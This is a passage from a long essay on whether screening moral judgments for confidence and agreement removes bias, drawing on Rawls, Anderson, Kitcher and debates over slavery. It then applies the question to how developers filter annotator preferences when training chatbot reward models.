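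Beisbart and colleagues suggest that their model could include a background theory, a fixed set of claims that neither the judgments nor the chosen theory may contradict. If those claims ruled out the slavery principle, no remaining principle would explain all three verdicts, and the person could no longer keep her whole starting position with a perfect score. She might still keep some of the verdicts, since ruling out one principle does not by itself establish its rival.

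The planter in 1850 also had background theories, and many of them supported his view. A wide process should at least have stopped Calhoun from relying on the 1840 census figures about insanity, since he knew they contained errors. He applied the method badly, and Rechnitzer and Schmidt can fairly say that the method gives us grounds to criticise him, since people cannot disregard evidence just because they would prefer to keep a belief.

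It is less clear what the method offers someone who has made an honest effort. A gambler who rejects probability theory will keep losing money, which may eventually change her mind, but a planter who believed the census suffered no such losses. The evidence that could have corrected him came mostly from enslaved people and abolitionists, and he had reasons, consistent with his other beliefs, to think both unreliable. Wide reflective equilibrium required him to consider their testimony but left him to decide how much weight to give it.

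Beisbart and Brun caution that no account of justification can produce sensible results from every input, and that a belief can be justified for one person at one time even though others know it is false. They add that some people may never reach an equilibrium, in which case the method has not justified their prejudice. These are reasonable limits on a theory of justification. They also mean that a person who wants protection from bias has to look for it in the evidence she consults, because reaching an equilibrium doesn't prove that she is protected.

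### Whether people can do without any selection

Rechnitzer and Schmidt concede that a filter can save time, which matters when a decision has a deadline. A hospital committee that must decide tonight who gets a bed cannot explore every hunch its members have.

But people have limited minds as well as limited time. In the model with seven sentences, Freivogel counts 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of judgments, or more than 2.5 million combinations. Each additional sentence roughly triples the number of sets of judgments, so ten sentences allow 59,048. Nobody can compare all the possible positions on a real question such as immigration. Beisbart and Brun accept that real people have to start with a selection of their judgments, that no rule determines which ones, and that the order in which people deal with conflicts can affect which position they reach.

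A person who uses no filter therefore still selects, probably starting with the judgments that come to mind most easily, which in a prejudiced society are likely to reflect the common view. She could do better by deliberately including some judgments that are unpopular or that she finds uncomfortable. Her selection, like Scanlon's confident judgments, should be only a first batch. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's case is much stronger against excluding judgments permanently than against choosing where to begin.

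### Whether the method settles anything

Schmidt has since proposed a minimal definition of the method that leaves out the demand for considered judgments, though he allows that people might justify that demand for particular uses. Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarise his definition in four requirements. A person must start from her current beliefs and the theories she thinks relevant. She must be prepared to revise any of them. She must search as widely as possible and consider her beliefs as a whole. She must identify the most plausible system of beliefs that her time and resources allow.

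Under this definition, someone can object to Rawls's conditions without objecting to reflective equilibrium. The definition also makes the method very hard to disagree with. Hopkins and Douglass could both have accepted all four requirements. The last requires each of them to adopt the most plausible system, but they disagreed about what was plausible.

In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), Tristram McPherson argues that reflective equilibrium neither explains how moral knowledge is possible nor gives people much guidance on how to acquire it. Beisbart and Brun discuss a similar objection from Richard Foley and Timothy Williamson. If the method is to consider all one's reasons and resolve conflicts as one thinks best, it is difficult to see what else a person could have done. The method gives no guidance on what counts as a reason or when to trust an intuition.

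Beisbart and Brun reply that the method does rule out treating any judgment as beyond revision. Hopkins seems to have treated the authority of scripture that way, so his reasoning at least counts as faulty under the method. They also compare the method with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilism does not specify which processes are reliable, and finding out takes separate research on processes such as eyesight and memory. They think a general theory of justification should likewise leave the question of which moral judgments deserve trust to more specific research.

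This is a fair defence of the theory, but accepting it still means granting most of McPherson's complaint in practice. Telling someone who worries about her own prejudices to make her beliefs coherent and keep them open to revision will not help her much. She needs to know, for instance, that listing the weaknesses in her own case reduces bias and that just reading about bias does not. She can use such findings before the process, as a filter, or during it, as reasons to give a judgment less weight.

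Folke Tersman, writing in the same collection as Schmidt, proposes a more specific rule. If a person learns that a peer (someone about as well placed to judge as she is) disagrees with her, she can no longer count her judgment as considered and should not start from it. Tersman hopes the rule will make people less likely to end up with radically different moral views. He accepts that it also leaves them with fewer judgments, which may then fit several theories equally well. The rule could have removed the planter's verdict on runaways, since every runaway disagreed with it, but only if the planter had been willing to regard a runaway as his peer.

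## Conditions on who is heard

A planter can refuse to regard a runaway slave as his peer and still carry on with reflective equilibrium undisturbed, and no screening condition that he applies to himself rules out this refusal. Some philosophers would therefore place conditions on the group's process instead of the individual judge's state of mind. A judgment about how to treat people would then count only after certain people had spoken, however calm and confident the judge was. Rawls's 1951 fair-hearing test was a limited version of this, though he defended it only as a way to collect facts.

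### Anderson's corrective practices

Elizabeth Anderson bases her proposal on contractualism, the view that the right principles are those everyone could agree to live by. In her interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast, she says that what people can accept is partly an empirical question. Philosophers are a small and unrepresentative group, so they are badly placed to answer it alone.

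Anderson's account begins with the claim that people with the power to enforce their demands find it hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. As Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson thinks they bend the facts or the principle until an obligation no longer seems to apply, often without noticing. After emancipation, for example, white observers saw freed people refusing to work long hours and concluded that they were unfit for freedom. In fact, the freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. The same observers admired the ideal of being one's own boss, but did not recognise it when Black farmers put it into practice.

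Argument among the powerful does not remove a bias they share, because they can ignore anyone without it. Anderson says that southern defenders of segregation were happy to set aside a table and let people talk forever, since the talk changed nothing.

Correction therefore has to come from the people who live under the rule. They must make claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms". Anderson calls this contention, and it includes petitions, strikes, boycotts and everyday resistance. Enslaved people walked off plantations without a pass, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. These acts put pressure on the powerful and showed them that slaves did not accept their condition. In the French Caribbean and the American South, according to Tam's summary, the authorities responded to unrest by granting slaves some rights, such as free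 Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain about abuse. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to see slaves as objects of pity and protection, by demanding full political and legal rights.

The last step is to try out new arrangements, which Anderson calls experiments in living. She regards deliberation as a kind of forecast, and points out that people often regret decisions they made carefully with all the information they had. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats the labour systems that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as such experiments. Freed people contested the terms, and she argues that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone. She also wants those affected to help interpret the results, since a planter who counts barrels of sugar may see a failure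 where a freed woman who now grows her own corn sees a success.

Tam doubts that this account fits the British campaign against the slave trade, one of Anderson's main examples. The campaign began in 1787, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. Most of those who signed the petitions and boycotted sugar and rum were white Britons, and people enslaved in the colonies had no equal or direct part in it. Tam also argues that many Britons already knew slavery was wrong, but loyalty to shared expectations about commerce and national honour held them back, and that the abolitionists succeeded by turning the trade into a national disgrace.

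If Tam is right, a society can recognise a great wrong before its victims can confront it on equal terms. But most British abolitionists misjudged what freed people would want to do, as Condorcet had in France. So victims may be needed more for working out what should replace a wrong than for recognising it.

### The comparison with blinded drug trials

In a double-blind placebo-controlled trial, some patients receive a drug and others a dummy treatment that looks the same. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received which, so a doctor who hopes the drug works cannot favour the patients who took it. Anderson thinks moral inquiry needs comparable tools against the biases of power. She says conclusions reached with these tools deserve more confidence than conclusions reached without them, though they are not guaranteed to be true.

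Conditions on who is heard share an advantage with blinding, which does not require a doctor to find her own bias. Experiments by Pronin and her colleagues suggest she would probably fail to find it. Likewise, a planter does not have to notice his own prejudice for a slave's testimony to go on the record. Other people can check whether the hearing took place, but not whether the planter was as calm or disinterested as he says.

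Blinding, however, withholds information that a biased person might misuse, whereas contention gives him information he would prefer to avoid. Rawls's veil of ignorance also withholds information, so it is much closer to blinding. Contention leaves the planter knowing exactly what he stands to lose, so he can go on resisting what he hears.

It is also harder to show that contention removes bias than to show that blinding does. Medical researchers can ask blinded and unblinded doctors to assess the same patients and measure how far their ratings differ. Anderson relies mainly on history, and we accept the abolition of slavery as evidence that her method removes bias partly because we approve of the result. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, to avoid assuming that our present beliefs are correct.

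She could use factual predictions, rather than moral results, to support the method. Condorcet and Van Evrie, for example, predicted that immediate freedom would do harm. These predictions were testable, and freed people's own conduct was the best evidence against them. If groups that hear from the people concerned make fewer such mistakes, that is a good reason to trust their process, whatever moral conclusion they reach. Some historical evidence suggests that they do, but nobody has measured the effect of hearing from those people as researchers have measured the effect of blinding.

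The comparison also understates the role of the affected people in Anderson's own theory. For a contractualist, a person's refusal to live under a rule bears directly on whether the rule is right, whereas a patient's refusal to accept the result of a drug trial has no bearing on whether the drug works. Excluding slaves from an inquiry into slavery is therefore a more basic mistake than failing to blind a trial, because it leaves out much of what the inquiry is about.

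### Kitcher's rules for a moral conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a more formal procedure in *Moral Progress* (2021). He regards morality as a social technology that early humans developed because they responded too little to one another's needs, and moral progress as solving the problems that this limited responsiveness still causes. He believes that past changes, such as the abolition of slavery, could have come faster with a better method.

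Kellogg (2022) lists the eleven principles of Kitcher's method in a review of the book. The process begins with a complaint. A situation is provisionally problematic if some person or group resents that accepted morality permits it. Since nobody can investigate every complaint at once, well-informed representatives of the society's different views decide which are urgent, and they must start with some sympathy for the people complaining.

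An urgent complaint then goes to what Kitcher calls an ideal conversation, which has three requirements:

- Someone represents the perspective of every stakeholder.
- Each proposal, and each judgment offered in support of it, is consistent with the best information available.
- The participants are mutually engaged, which Testini (2024), in another review of *Moral Progress*, describes as deep mutual respect and sympathy.

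A proposed change is justified if the participants in an ideal conversation would endorse it. It counts as progress if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further justified changes.

Testini regrets that Kitcher does not explain how his position differs from Anderson's. Kitcher asks that each perspective be represented and relies on conversation, while Anderson wants the people themselves to take part and relies on conflict. A commentator in Kitcher's book objects that much moral progress has been "a history of power" rather than of conversation. Kellogg mentions the American suffragists, whom nobody invited into the conversation. Kitcher treats their exclusion as an error that a better method would correct.

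The two accounts can be combined, since protest can force a complaint onto the agenda and Kitcher's rules describe what should happen next. But his standard is what an ideal conversation *would* endorse, and no actual conversation is ideal. He also accepts that people cannot assemble a group for every moral problem. According to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), he advises individuals to follow the general course of the conversation that the relevant group would have. A planter who takes this advice has to imagine what his slaves would say, and he will probably imagine that they are content.

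Real meetings protect against this better. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher considers France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start. It brought together 150 people chosen by lot to propose climate policies. He would like similar groups to meet all over the world and then talk to one another.

### Public forms of reflective equilibrium

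Anderson and Kitcher would largely replace private moral reasoning. Others keep reflective equilibrium but take some of its material from the public. In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (2017), Baderin sorts these proposals by who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgments and who fits them together, all of which the philosopher does in the usual version.

For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit conducted in-depth interviews, discussed their own theory with the interviewees, and revised it in response to the theories and intuitions they heard. Baderin thinks this expects too much of public opinion. She would ask the public only for judgments about cases, while the philosopher supplies the principles and fits them to those judgments. In her classification, David Miller reverses this division and takes the principles from the public.

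Baderin's reason resembles Rawls's requirement that judgments be intuitive. A philosopher who has defended a principle for years may be unable to judge a case without applying it. People with no theory to defend can supply judgments that test the principle more fairly. Consulting them protects well against the peculiarities of philosophers, but not against a prejudice the public shares. A survey of white Georgians in 1850 would have produced many judgments uninfluenced by philosophical theory, most of them in favour of slavery. Interviews like Wolff and de-Shalit's protect better if the interviewees include the people the theory concerns.

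| Proposal | Who must take part | What they must know | Who settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | The people who live under a rule, including the least powerful | How the rule affects them, and how trials of alternatives turned out | The people living under the rule, by accepting or resisting it |
| Kitcher | Representatives of every stakeholder's perspective | The best available information, and one another's needs and feelings | The whole conversation |
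| Wolff and de-Shalit | Philosophers and interviewees | Their own experience and the theory under discussion | Mainly the philosophers |
| Baderin | A philosopher and members of the public | The facts of the case they are judging | The philosopher |

### Deciding who is affected

Before anyone can apply these conditions, someone has to decide whom to include. Testini argues that Kitcher's conversation seems to assume that everyone has an equal right to join it, which is already a moral judgment. Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* similarly argues that the view of John Dewey, the American philosopher on whom both Kitcher and Anderson draw, depends on core liberal principles. Slavery's defenders rejected such principles. Fitzhugh could have replied that masters already represented their slaves, just as fathers speak for small children.

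The best reply distinguishes being affected from being entitled to an equal say. Fitzhugh claimed that slavery suited slaves, so he did not deny that it affected them, and their testimony was the most direct evidence of whether it suited them. Even a father who makes every decision for his child asks the child where it hurts. A rule that requires only that people be heard therefore assumes much less than a rule that gives everyone a vote.

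A hearing also avoids the circularity that worried Rawls, because it does not guarantee a verdict. A planter who listened to his slaves would know what they thought but could still conclude that he may own them.

Kitcher's full procedure assumes more, since a conversation in which every stakeholder is represented must endorse the result. If actual slaveholders had taken part, they could have blocked abolition. Kitcher can answer that they would not have done so if they had felt real sympathy for the slaves. But then their sympathy corrects the prejudice, and a rule about who attends cannot produce sympathy. Lalumera (2025) notes in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded* that including everyone conflicts with requiring virtuous participants. A strict demand for sympathy could exclude slaveholders, but also a former slave who feels no sympathy for them.

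Using resentment to decide who may complain is also difficult, because whether displeasure counts as a stake is itself a moral question. A man who resents the marriage of the two women next door, for example, can say that it affects him. It seems best to hear him anyway and ask what he has actually lost because of the marriage, since hearing a complaint does not mean granting it.

Kitcher also has a rule for disputes about exclusion. If someone argues that a group's complaints deserve no sympathy because certain ways of life are unsuitable for people like them, that argument must itself be the subject of a further inquiry. Fitzhugh would have had to defend his claim that Black adults were like children, for which he had very little evidence. Somebody must still choose who takes part in the further inquiry, so the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, but it does require the person who wants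 to exclude others to produce evidence.

### Those who cannot speak and those who do not complain

People can correct a bias even when its victims cannot contest it. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and children, though neither group campaigned for them. If correction always required the victims to contest the bias, nobody could ever correct a bias against caged hens or infants like those the Greeks abandoned, who cannot argue their case, or against people who will be born in 2150, who cannot even resist.

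One answer is to appoint representatives. Kitcher wants future generations represented through moral imagination, which he thinks schools should help to develop. In a discussion of democracy between species, Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon consider giving animals a formal place in political institutions or protecting them with inviolable rights. Such rights would protect animals even if their representatives did a poor job, but people would first have to settle what animals are owed.

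A representative is more reliable when evidence can correct her. Anderson treats a person's escape from a plantation as evidence of what that person wanted, and animal behaviour can also be evidence. A hen that repeatedly pushes through a heavy door to reach a nest shows something about what she values. Future people provide no such evidence, so their representatives can only reason from needs those people will almost certainly have, such as clean water. The conditions are weakest for future people, but participants in a meeting are still less likely to forget them if someone there must speak for them.

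Other people could complain but do not. Kitcher calls it "false consciousness" when people accept a restriction that does not serve them, as when women believe that a profession is unsuitable for women. He therefore requires societies to review such restrictions periodically even when nobody objects.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* uses a distinction from Rawls to argue that Kitcher has no basis for this requirement. An imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, aims at a result that is correct independently of the procedure, and sometimes fails to reach it. A pure procedure, such as a fair lottery, makes whatever result it produces fair. If moral progress is just whatever the right conversation produces, and nobody has raised a complaint, then a review has no error to discover.

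This is a serious problem for Kitcher's theory of progress, but not for someone who only wants to screen judgments for bias. She can treat the conversation as an imperfect procedure, which it makes sense to review for mistakes. The paper's practical objection is harder to dismiss. People almost never discover a moral problem unless someone tells them about it, so reviewers who share the common assumption may find nothing. A useful review would make it safe to complain, as it was for Scheman's Alice in her discussion group but never for Colonel Lloyd's slaves.

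### When protesters are wrong

Anderson concedes in *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014) that social movements are not inherently progressive, either in their demands or in how well they help people learn. The British abolitionists assembled many of the methods campaigners still use, including local chapters, petitions and slogans, and anyone can adopt them. Large numbers of supporters do not show that a movement is progressive either. Anderson says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against slavery, this is strong evidence that not everyone can accept it. But many white southerners also organised against mixed schools.

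Anderson suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. This helps when everyone agrees who is powerful and what is true. But the crowd outside Central High School in Little Rock could have claimed to be speaking truth to power because it was resisting the federal courts. Anderson sympathised with the anger of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, at favours for big business, but thought its members listened to too narrow a range of opinion.

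A better test is to apply the same condition to the movement and ask whether the protesters have heard from the people their demands would affect. The Little Rock crowd had not listened to Elizabeth Eckford and was trying to keep her out of the school. This test does not require deciding beforehand whether segregation is wrong.

A condition on who is heard can still give awkward results, because a movement with a just aim may also fail to listen. British abolitionists who never asked slaves what they wanted would fail the condition. That is a reason to distrust their plans for life after slavery, but hardly a reason to doubt their opposition to slavery, since slaves had shown by escaping that they opposed it too.

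### Errors caught and costs

Conditions on who is heard can catch mistakes that a calm, confident and disinterested person would miss. Such a person may hold false beliefs about what other people want or can do, overlook harms they have never experienced, or miss solutions that nobody present has thought of. A pregnant slave, for example, could have told Condorcet to free mothers along with their babies.

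The conditions are less effective against a mistaken principle. Hopkins already accepted that slavery might be a physical evil, so further testimony about suffering might not have changed his reading of the Bible. The conditions also fail when everyone, including those harmed, shares the mistake.

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo argue that greater demographic diversity improves scientific knowledge only some of the time, because people from different groups may not bring different knowledge. They mostly favour what they call virtual diversity, in which scientists take responsibility for learning from people with relevant experience. In moral inquiry this would take less effort than assembling everyone, but the expert would decide what to learn and from whom, so a prejudiced expert would choose badly.

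A full hearing can take decades to happen. Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, and the amendment that gave American women the vote was not ratified until 1920. Someone who refused to rely on any judgment about women's suffrage until the country had properly heard women would have waited most of a lifetime. People can also use a hearing to delay, as the segregationists did at their table.

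Conflict does the most harm to those least able to bear it. Slaves who broke tools risked a whipping, and those who ran away risked being sold. If a complaint counts only once it disrupts the lives of the powerful, the victims have to risk further harm to correct other people's prejudices. It would be fairer to put the burden on the person making the judgment. Before she relies on a view about how to treat some group, she should find out what the group's members say about that view, beginning with those who disagree with her. A Northerner in 1850 could have done this in an evening by reading Douglass's *Narrative*.

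## Filtering human feedback by confidence and agreement

Companies that build AI chatbots pay annotators to compare a chatbot's answers, and use the comparisons to teach it how to talk about illness, politics or a quarrel between neighbours. Before training, they often discard comparisons on which an annotator had only a weak preference, or on which several annotators disagreed. These filters resemble Rawls's tests of certitude and agreement and have some of the same weaknesses.

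### From comparisons to a trained model

In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator reads a user's request and two possible answers, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer A:

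P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable.

The formula does not separate random error from a real difference of opinion. If A wins 80% of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is about 1.4, whether every annotator prefers A but picks B by mistake a fifth of the time or a fifth of the annotators always prefer B. Either way, the chatbot learns to give answer A.

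### Strength of preference

Developers often ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to ignore this rating and use only which answer the annotator preferred. Some developers do use the rating, in one of two ways.

Meta's report on an earlier chatbot, *Llama 2* (2023), describes four levels of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained the reward model to score the preferred answer further above the other when the preference was stronger. Training with this margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner but also pushed scores towards the extremes. Lambert says Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as it scaled up training.

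NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead gives strong preferences more weight. Annotators rated the winning answer as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and the researchers multiplied the training penalty for each comparison by that number. The table shows the penalty when the winning answer already leads by 1.

| Method | Slightly better | Much better |
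|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength: −log P | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin: subtract the strength from the gap first | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Scaled: multiply the penalty by the strength | 0.31 | 0.94 |

On a standard test of reward models, the scaled version scored 92.7% and the other two scored 91.5%, so the strength ratings seem to contain some useful information. Scaling is also closer to what Knight recommends for hesitant judgments, since it still gives slight preferences some weight.

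Strength is not quite the same as confidence. An annotator may be certain that one answer is only slightly better, and the lowest level in Llama 2 combined the two. Strength can also depend on who manages the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA dataset in which annotators managed by one contractor mostly gave firm preferences, while those managed by another gave many more slight ones. The researchers suspect that the first contractor had trained its annotators to be decisive, although the second group may have had easier requests. If the training was responsible, weighting by strength partly favors judgments because of how a contractor trained its annotators.

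*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a more recent project, did exclude weak preferences. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of the comparisons. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called one slightly better (59%). The researchers then trained and tested their model on only the strong preferences, 291 of 673.

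They deserve credit for checking stability before filtering by strength, which few developers do. But with so few repeats, a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, slight preferences that people repeat 59% of the time may still contain some information, and the filter discarded more than half of all preferences to remove them.

### Removing disagreement

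NVIDIA filters out disagreement much more strictly than weak preferences. In both datasets, three to five annotators independently rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Otherwise they averaged the three ratings and rounded the result, and they did not train on pairs that came out at zero.

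Suppose five annotators compare two answers and give ratings of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The two who gave −3 think the first answer is much better, perhaps because the second contains an insult that the others missed. The three closest ratings, 1, 2 and 2, average 1.7, so the pair of answers enters the training data as a clear win for the second, with no indication in the label that two of the five annotators strongly disagreed.

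In the 2024 dataset, the limit on spread removed 10% of the pairs, and 22% of the remainder came out at zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first steps and 0.878 at the end, measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data, but removing the ratings that disagree will raise any measure of agreement, whether or not those ratings were mistaken.

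The best argument for the procedure is that most of these comparisons are not moral judgments. The 2025 dataset has more than 40,000 pairs, many about science, programming or foreign languages, and the researchers had already removed potentially unsafe requests and answers, including those containing stereotypes. When four programmers say that some code works and a fifth disagrees, the fifth has often made a mistake. The best conventional reward model trained on the data scored 82.4% on a test where the previous best had scored 70.1%. That comparison was between whole datasets, so it does not isolate the filter's effect, but the results give no sign that the filter did serious harm on questions of this kind.

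Other developers filter in similar ways. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports dropping 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on which response was better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) replaces most of the human agreement with agreement between two reward models, and reverses some of the original labels. When people checked, they agreed with 86% of the labels the procedure had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. This is good evidence that the procedure corrects careless labels, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that it reduces systematic bias, because people who share a bias with the reward models would agree with the biased labels.

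### When a fifth of the annotators object

Suppose a fifth of all annotators find a certain kind of joke demeaning and always label it harmful, while the others never do. The developer draws five annotators at random for each joke. The chance that exactly *k* of them object is:

C(5, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(5−*k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. The chance of three objectors is 5.12%, of four 0.64% and of five 0.03%, so a simple majority labels about 5.8% of the jokes harmful. Now suppose the developer keeps only the jokes on which at least four annotators agree. At least four object to 0.67% of the jokes, and at least four accept 73.73%. The filter therefore keeps about 74% of the jokes, and only 0.9% of those have the label "harmful".

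The same figures apply if annotators compare such a joke with a blander answer and all but the objecting fifth prefer the joke. The table's last column gives the gap in scores that a reward model would learn from each set of labels.

| Treatment of the labels | Items kept | Share of labels that side with the objectors | Lead of the joke in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every annotator's label | 100% | 20% | 1.4 |
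| Majority of five | 100% | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| At least four of five agree | 74% | 0.9% | 4.7 |
| All five agree | 33% | 0.1% | 6.9 |

Adding annotators would almost completely hide the objectors' view, even though one person in five holds it. With 25 annotators per joke instead of five, a simple majority would label only about 0.04% of the jokes harmful. The developer would also pay five times as much for the labels.

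If the joke is harmless and each annotator presses the wrong button a fifth of the time, the calculation is the same. Mistakes fall from 20% to 5.8% and 0.9%, and the filter works as intended. A developer who sees only that four people accepted a joke and one objected cannot tell which situation she is in. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and merely offensive posts, has this problem with three annotators per post, because a two-to-one split may mean that somebody misread the post.

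### Repeating items

Showing the same joke to the same people again would help separate slips from real views. Someone who objected by mistake this week has only a 20% chance of objecting next week, while someone who really finds the joke objectionable will nearly always object again. A developer could repeat a few items for each annotator after several days, swapping the order of the two answers so that a habit of choosing the one on the left isn't mistaken for a consistent view.

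Some researchers already check whether annotators rate consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than whether a joke is demeaning.

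*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found less consistency in two existing datasets. In one, an annotator had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

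Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Most of these changes made the verdict stricter, because the more consistent half of the annotators had rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetrical noise, since less consistent annotators tend to give more permissive ratings. But an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict herself much, so a filter on consistency could favour people who condemn almost everything. The researchers leave open whether such a filter would improve a reward model.

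They also point out that consistency cannot reveal when annotators understand a question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, as will someone who applies the same prejudice every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency within individuals in this dataset, as one would expect of random error. However, *PluriHarms*, which studied the same data, found that traits such as education and experience of toxic content helped explain disagreement between individuals. A developer who removes only unstable ratings is therefore less likely to exclude a particular group's views than one who removes every rating that departs from the majority.

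### What annotators disagree about

Much disagreement over chatbot answers concerns taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two datasets, including ratings that developers normally leave out when they publish only a combined label. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers excluded pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

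The researchers then sorted samples of these disputes by cause. More than three quarters involved unclear requests or matters of style, such as how long or how technical an answer should be. For example, two annotators might disagree about whether someone choosing between a gold and a silver necklace wants 53 words of advice or 356. Length played a part in 38% of the disputes in one dataset and 44% in the other, while factual mistakes and similar errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain, but simple error clearly does not explain most of the disagreement.

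A filter on agreement removes disputes about chatbot refusals as well as disputes about necklaces. In one of the datasets, about a fifth of the disputes concerned how a chatbot should refuse a request, and another 5% concerned whether it should refuse at all. Dropping a dispute about necklaces does little moral harm, but a developer probably needs more guidance on refusals.

Research on offensive language shows more directly that disagreement can be related to people's beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with politically and demographically varied participants. Those who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic, and posts in African American English as more toxic, than others did.

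This finding counts against treating a dissenting label as an error, since people who do not mind an insult may outvote a Black annotator who objects to it. It also counts against assuming that every stable disagreement deserves respect. If most of the pool held racist beliefs, the majority's labels would mark ordinary Black speech as toxic, and if only a few did, keeping every label would preserve their prejudice along with everyone else's views.

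For Google's *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most projects. A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert saw a danger that the majority did not in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%.

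With 104 people per conversation, careless mistakes should largely cancel out, so most of this gap must have another cause. The expert was not necessarily right, though. The company's experts also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have recognised policy violations that ordinary people would not call unsafe. But a developer who relied on the crowd's majority would have treated nearly a third of the 350 conversations as safe when the expert had labelled them unsafe, and higher agreement among the crowd would have given her no sign of this.

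Removing the 19 annotators also changed the balance of men and women. The researchers looked for sensible signs of carelessness, such as very fast answers or the same label for every conversation. According to their figures for the group before and after the removal, 14 of the 19 were men, so the check removed 23% of the men but only 8% of the women. The men may have been less careful, but men and women sometimes judge such material differently. A check on carelessness can therefore change whose views a dataset represents, and a developer ought to compare the makeup of the group before and after such a check.

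Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on topics related to gender. Men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so neither group has a single view that a developer could look up.

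More recent work suggests that majority labels often hide what smaller groups object to. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to infer the rules that different groups of annotators seem to follow. Most groups' rules picked out material that they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. Developers who look only at overall results may miss these differences. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), ordinary annotators and screened experts disagreed substantially about individual pairs of answers, yet both groups' choices ranked the same six AI models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the ranking 86% of the time.

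### Keeping every label

Ali and colleagues compared training on all the ratings, the simplest alternative to a filter, with several other treatments of the same data. About three people had rated each answer, and they disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the answers. The researchers trained each of seven small models to be less toxic, once with each version of the labels, and had another AI system score the results from 0 to 1.

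| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

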